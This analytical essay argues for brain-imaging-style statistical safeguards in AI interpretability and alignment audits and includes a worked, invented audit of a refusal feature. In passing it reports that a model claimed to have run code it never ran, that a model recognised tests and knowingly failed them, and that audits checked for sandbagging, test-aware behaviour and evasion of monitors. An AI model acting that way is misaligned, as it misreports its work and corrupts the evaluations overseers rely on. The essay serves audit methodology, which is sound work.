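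Other audits translate activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a true description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool pointed to cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers checked their case studies with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. Planting a known fault also shows whether an audit can find a problem that exists. The researchers used a model that had been misaligned on purpose, and agents with the tool investigated it better than the baselines did.

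Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the most detailed recent example. The audit used transcripts that the company's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. A Claude-based investigator read each transcript alongside descriptions of the activations, looking for places where the internal state differed from what the model said or included more than its behaviour showed. Claude then grouped the findings into behavioural patterns, which people reviewed. Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in these patterns.

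This audit pools findings even though it doesn't average them, because each group turns findings from single transcripts into a statement about what the model does. Starting from flagged transcripts is a sensible way to look for problems, and finding nothing severe in even the worst ones is somewhat reassuring, provided the monitoring catches severe cases. But flagged transcripts can't show how common a pattern is, just as a neuron's strongest examples can't show what it usually responds to. Anthropic reports human review as a control, but doesn't report a comparison with unflagged transcripts or a test on cases where the internal state was known to be absent.

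One finding shows why such a test would help. In a coding session with no tools for running code, the model wrote that the second version of a program "wins decisively" in its runs. According to the descriptions of its activations, it had never run anything. The session proves the model's statement false, but the conclusion that the model knew this depends on the descriptions, which might merely reflect what anyone could infer from the conversation, whether or not that knowledge influenced the reply. The auditors could give the tool that produces the descriptions a session in which the model had run the program and reported the same result. If the descriptions mentioned fabrication there too, they would be poor evidence of what the model knew.

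Random sampling lets an audit put an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs, which flagged transcripts cannot do, however many there are. According to the same card, Anthropic looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in 500 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of chemical and biological capabilities and 300 from cybersecurity tests. A grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader reliably recognises sandbagging, the true rates are below 0.6% and 1%, respectively, with 95% confidence.

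*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic counted the transcripts in which Claude Mythos 5.2's evaluation awareness seemed connected to a concrete choice. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that there seemed to be such a connection. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

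These figures are prevalence estimates that haven't been corrected for false positives. If the method scored 20% of transcripts in which awareness played no part at 6 or higher, the correction from brain imaging would reduce Mythos 5.2's rate from 43% to 29% and Opus 5's from 32% to 15%. Mythos 5.2's rate would then be almost twice Opus 5's, instead of one third higher.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. Awareness can go with good or bad conduct. The patterns in Mythos 5.1 included silently recognising a test and behaving well, but also recognising a test and knowingly failing it. Both would count towards the 43%. Inhibiting the awareness and measuring what changes, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, would address this objection.

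Outside testers may have no access to a model's internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The research organisation METR (2026) tested this model before its release, during ten business days of access through an API, which lets programs send prompts and receive replies. METR examined whether the model would speed up AI research and did not assess alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

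### Does the argument from brain imaging hold?

The case for copying safeguards from brain imaging has four premises: pooled attribution has the same structure as group brain mapping, this structure caused the errors in brain imaging, the safeguards worked there, and they would also work on neural networks.

The parallel with neuroimaging is clearest in circuit studies. It is weaker in audits that describe activations in words, which have no average to test but still select striking cases and generalise from them.

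This structure caused only some of the errors. The highest of many noisy averages is usually an overestimate, whatever the averages measure, and ignoring the variation between stimuli makes any average look too certain. Both errors follow from arithmetic, so an auditor can derive them without referring to brains. Two other problems had causes specific to brain scans. The cluster formulas failed because of spatial noise, and samples were small because scanning is expensive.

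As for the remedies, the evidence is good for permutation tests, varied stimuli and larger samples, but much weaker for preregistration and checklists.

Whether a remedy transfers depends on its assumptions. A permutation test assumes that the labels are interchangeable, which can be as true of prompts as of people. But brain imaging offers no ready solution for several circuits that explain a network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

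- The estimate varies with the data or the settings.
- Even the best available explanation fits poorly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The researcher measures something other than what the claim is about.

Standard statistics address the variation in estimates, and comparing a model with null networks reveals many cases where a measurement doesn't support the claim based on it. But choosing between competing explanations usually takes new interventions. An auditor could therefore adopt every safeguard from brain imaging and still report one of several equally good circuits as the only one.

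The comparison with neuroimaging helps identify where errors may occur, but evidence that they do occur in networks has to come from studying networks. For example, researchers have found that circuits differ between templates and that partly random dictionaries score almost as well as trained ones.

### Where networks are easier to audit, and where they are harder

An auditor with full access can read every activation in a network without scanner noise and can easily test new inputs. Most importantly, the auditor can remove a component and see what changes, while an ordinary fMRI study shows only that activity in a region accompanies a task.

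Intervening on everything takes a lot of compute, though. According to Méloux and colleagues, exact patching takes two forward passes (runs of the model) per edge and input. For GPT-2 small and 500 prompts, that is over 32 million passes. Wu and colleagues note that edge attribution patching scores all components in two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, or 1,500 passes for 500 prompts. An auditor can therefore use the faster method to find a few candidates and then test those with exact interventions.

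Because inputs are easy to generate, an audit can also use so many that trivial effects become statistically significant. If a component's mean effect is one hundredth of the standard deviation between prompts, the expected $t$ is 0.1 with 100 independent prompts but 10 with a million. An auditor therefore needs to decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter.

An audit's conclusions apply only to the weights it tested. The activations in the Mythos 5.1 audit came from an early snapshot, so applying the findings to the released model means assuming that they still hold for the final weights. Repeating some of the measurements on those weights would test that assumption.

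The audited developer may also choose the inputs. Suppose 20% of the possible templates trigger a harmful mechanism. A random sample of 20 templates would miss all of them only about 1% of the time. A developer who tries 100 templates and submits 20 harmless ones will always leave them out, and the resulting statistics would not reveal the selection. The selection need not be deliberate, because a template that makes the model behave strangely can easily look like a faulty test item.

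Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. People in a scanner also know researchers are observing them, but an audit is supposed to predict what the model will do when nobody is testing it. An auditor can reduce this problem by drawing inputs from real use and by repeating key measurements while inhibiting the model's awareness that it is being tested.

### Adopt, adapt or drop

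| Safeguard in brain imaging | Decision | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data for selection and measurement | Adopt | Keep each template entirely on one side |
| Correction for the number of locations searched | Adopt | Count every layer and method tried |
| Sharing maps before thresholding | Adopt | Publish the scores of all components |
| Prevalence alongside the mean | Adopt | Report the share of inputs above a stated effect size |
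| Running all defensible analyses | Adopt | Keep apart settings that answer different questions |
| Stimuli as a random effect | Adapt | Treat templates as the random sample |
| Common space | Adapt | Match tokens by role, image parts by content and unstable features by the space they share |
| Scans with no effect to find | Adapt | Use null networks or comparable features |
| Preregistration | Adapt | Fix the model and the claim before the auditor draws the inputs |
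| Larger samples | Adapt | Add templates, not just prompts |
| Cluster-size formulas | Drop | Use permutation for image maps |
| Smoothing | Drop | Components have no spatial neighbours |
| Sign flipping with one group of inputs | Drop | Keep it only for designs that swap two labels |
| Repeated scans of the same case | Drop | A deterministic network repeats its answer |

Treating templates as random would change how developers calculate uncertainty. In one test, Anthropic asked models to complete harmful side tasks without alerting a monitor. It estimated uncertainty by resampling attempts at 24 tasks, giving each task equal weight. The resulting intervals describe new attempts at the same tasks, but a claim about covert behaviour in general would also need to account for variation between tasks.

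Preregistration belongs in the table despite the weak evidence for it, because in an audit it also prevents the developer from narrowing the claim after seeing the results. It takes little more than a page of writing. Even with preregistration, the auditor needs to vary the settings.

An auditor who can adopt only three safeguards should probably choose new templates, a suitable null and a minimum effect size. Without new templates, held-out data can seem to confirm an effect that doesn't exist, as in the earlier example. A null shows whether the method would have produced the same result even with no real effect, and a minimum effect size keeps trivial effects out of the findings. Correcting for the number of tests is less urgent when the developer names a single feature in advance.

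### Auditing one claim about refusals

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a reporting workflow in which researchers state which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. They report the best explanation's remaining error, its uncertainty and whether other explanations fit equally well. They then test that explanation against explicit nulls and state the scope of the claim.

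Suppose a developer wants to shorten the safety tests it runs after each minor update of a language model. The developer claims that "this model relies on feature F when it refuses". F is one feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, unrelated to component F in the earlier examples. If F still responds to harmful requests after an update, the developer would assume that refusals still work and skip the full test. The numbers below are invented.

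The claim could mean that F is active when the model refuses, that it matters on average or that it matters for most refusals. The developer's plan needs the last of these, because an update could break refusals that don't depend on F while leaving F unchanged. The auditor defines the effect of F on a request $x$ as

$$d(x) = p(x) - p_{-F}(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model's reply begins with a refusal, and $p_{-F}(x)$ is the same probability after F has been removed from the activations. There are two estimands: the mean of $d$, and the share of requests on which $d$ is at least 0.2. The auditor and the developer agree beforehand that a smaller drop would not matter.

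The population is prohibited, single-message requests in English that the model refuses. Some are direct, and others use a story or role play. After the developer freezes the weights, the auditor draws 100 templates at random from real conversations and fills each with different requests. The auditor uses 20 templates as a pilot to choose how to remove F, and takes ten refused requests from each of the other 80. If the share has a standard deviation of 0.4 across templates, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points.

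| | Direct requests | Fictional requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Mean drop in refusal probability | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Share with a drop of at least 0.2 | 71% | 20% | 52% |
| 95% interval for the share | 63–79% | 9–31% | 43–60% |

The prevalence figures show that F matters for most direct requests but few fictional ones. From the mean alone, a reader could conclude that F matters for refusals in general. Without F, the model still refuses 61% of all requests, so the simple explanation that it refuses only when F is present is wrong for most of them.

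Part of the drop could be an artefact, because the auditor selected requests with a high probability of refusal and almost any disturbance will lower the average. The auditor therefore also removes, one at a time, 99 other features that are active about as often and as strongly as F. To save computation, this comparison uses only one request from each template, 80 in total. Removing F lowers the probability of refusal on these requests by 0.30. Removing the other features lowers it by 0.04 on average and by 0.11 at most, which gives a p-value of 1/100.

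A t test against zero would have been too lenient. If the effect of an average comparison feature varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.1, its $t$ is

$$\frac{0.04}{0.1/\sqrt{80}} \approx 3.6$$

and the auditor would conclude that refusals rely on almost any feature. An untrained network would not be a useful null either, because it doesn't refuse anything.

Removing F could also damage the model's general capabilities. In earlier work, Anthropic steered features at strengths from −20 to 20 and found that the model's capabilities degraded significantly outside −5 to 5. The auditor therefore compares the model's answers to 500 ordinary questions with and without F, and finds them equally good.

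The auditor then adds F to harmless requests, such as "How do I fit a lock?" instead of "How do I pick a lock?". The refusal rate rises from 2% to 64%, so F can cause refusals as well as support them.

To find out why F matters so little for fictional requests, the auditor uses attribution patching on the pilot templates to search for a backup and finds a second feature, K. On the fictional requests in the main sample, removing F alone causes a drop of at least 0.2 in 20% of cases, and removing K alone does so in 22%. Removing both does so in 68%, which is more than the 42% maximum if the two effects never combined. On many fictional requests, either feature can therefore largely sustain the refusal without the other. The 32% of requests that don't show such a drop even when both are removed may have further backups.

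A last test uses a checkpoint from before the model learned to refuse. In that checkpoint, F already responded to harmful requests but not to harmless ones. F therefore represents harmful content, and later training linked it to refusals. This undermines the developer's plan even for direct requests, because an update could break the link without changing how F responds.

| Step | Passes through the model |
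|---|---|
| Pilot: find 200 refused requests, try four ways of removing F | 1,050 |
| Find 800 refused requests among 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Remove F from each | 800 |
| Remove 99 other features on 80 requests | 7,920 |
| Run 800 harmless requests with and without added F | 1,600 |
| Search for a backup, then test K alone and with F | 1,200 |
| Answer 500 ordinary questions with and without F | 1,000 |
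| Run harmful and harmless requests on the earlier checkpoint | 1,600 |
| Total | 16,170 |

At 200 tokens per prompt, this comes to about 3.2 million tokens. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 investigations, most of them with many conversations, and would have used more tokens even at 1,000 per investigation. The intervals and p-values need no further passes because they reuse the scores. The auditor should also have people read some complete replies, because a model can begin with a refusal and then comply. Writing the requests and reading the replies would probably cost more than the computation.

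The conclusion could read:

> In the tested weights, removing feature F lowered the probability of refusal by at least 0.2 on 52% of refused requests (95% interval for new templates: 43–60%). The share was 71% for direct requests and 20% for fictional ones, where a second feature often served as a backup. F responds to harmful content and did so before the model learned to refuse. These results apply to single-message requests in English and do not show that refusals work whenever F responds.

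The developer should therefore keep the full test. F could still serve as an early warning, because if F stops responding, refusals of direct requests are probably at risk.

### Would formal rules slow a young field?

Researchers often make discoveries by following up odd observations they had not planned to test. They might pursue fewer of them if each one needed a declared estimand and a null. Rules can also become outdated quickly. Rules for averaged attributions would have provided little guidance on natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026.

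*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly accepts this concern. It exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. It also exempts studies of how well people understand explanations, and systems that researchers can't describe with a fixed distribution of inputs. Its mathematical framework is meant to help researchers plan studies, so papers need not use the notation, but they should still report nulls, uncertainty and scope. The paper argues that this takes little computation. Several nulls take one forward pass or less, and none of the methods that analyse a finished model requires retraining it.

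Such tests save more time when more leads are false. Suppose a team has 100 leads, of which ten are real. Following up one lead takes four weeks, and testing it against a null takes two working days. Following up all of them would take 400 weeks. A test that detects 80% of real effects and passes 5% of false ones would leave about 12 or 13 leads. Testing and follow-up together would take about 90 weeks, but the team would lose two real leads. If 80 of the 100 leads were real, the same procedure would take about 300 weeks and lose 16 real ones. Strict testing is therefore least attractive when most leads are real. The results from random networks and partly random dictionaries suggest that interpretability researchers cannot yet assume that most of their leads are.

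The exemption for exploratory work needs a limit, because an exploratory finding can later support a release decision. For example, the Mythos 5.1 audit of flagged transcripts was largely a search for interesting cases. That is a legitimate use of the transcripts, but the card presents the results as evidence about the reliability of its alignment assessment. It would be reasonable to apply the safeguards as soon as a decision depends on a finding, even if the work began as exploration.

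The exemption for changing inputs is more troublesome because users constantly give AI agents new tasks, so it could cover many of the systems that most need an audit. An auditor can instead define a population narrow enough to sample, such as last month's coding requests, and draw conclusions only about that population.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that the workflow also doesn't stop researchers from choosing a question that favours their preferred explanation. The workflow only requires them to disclose the choice. Having an independent auditor choose the inputs would be a stronger protection, but the auditor would need access to the model's internals.
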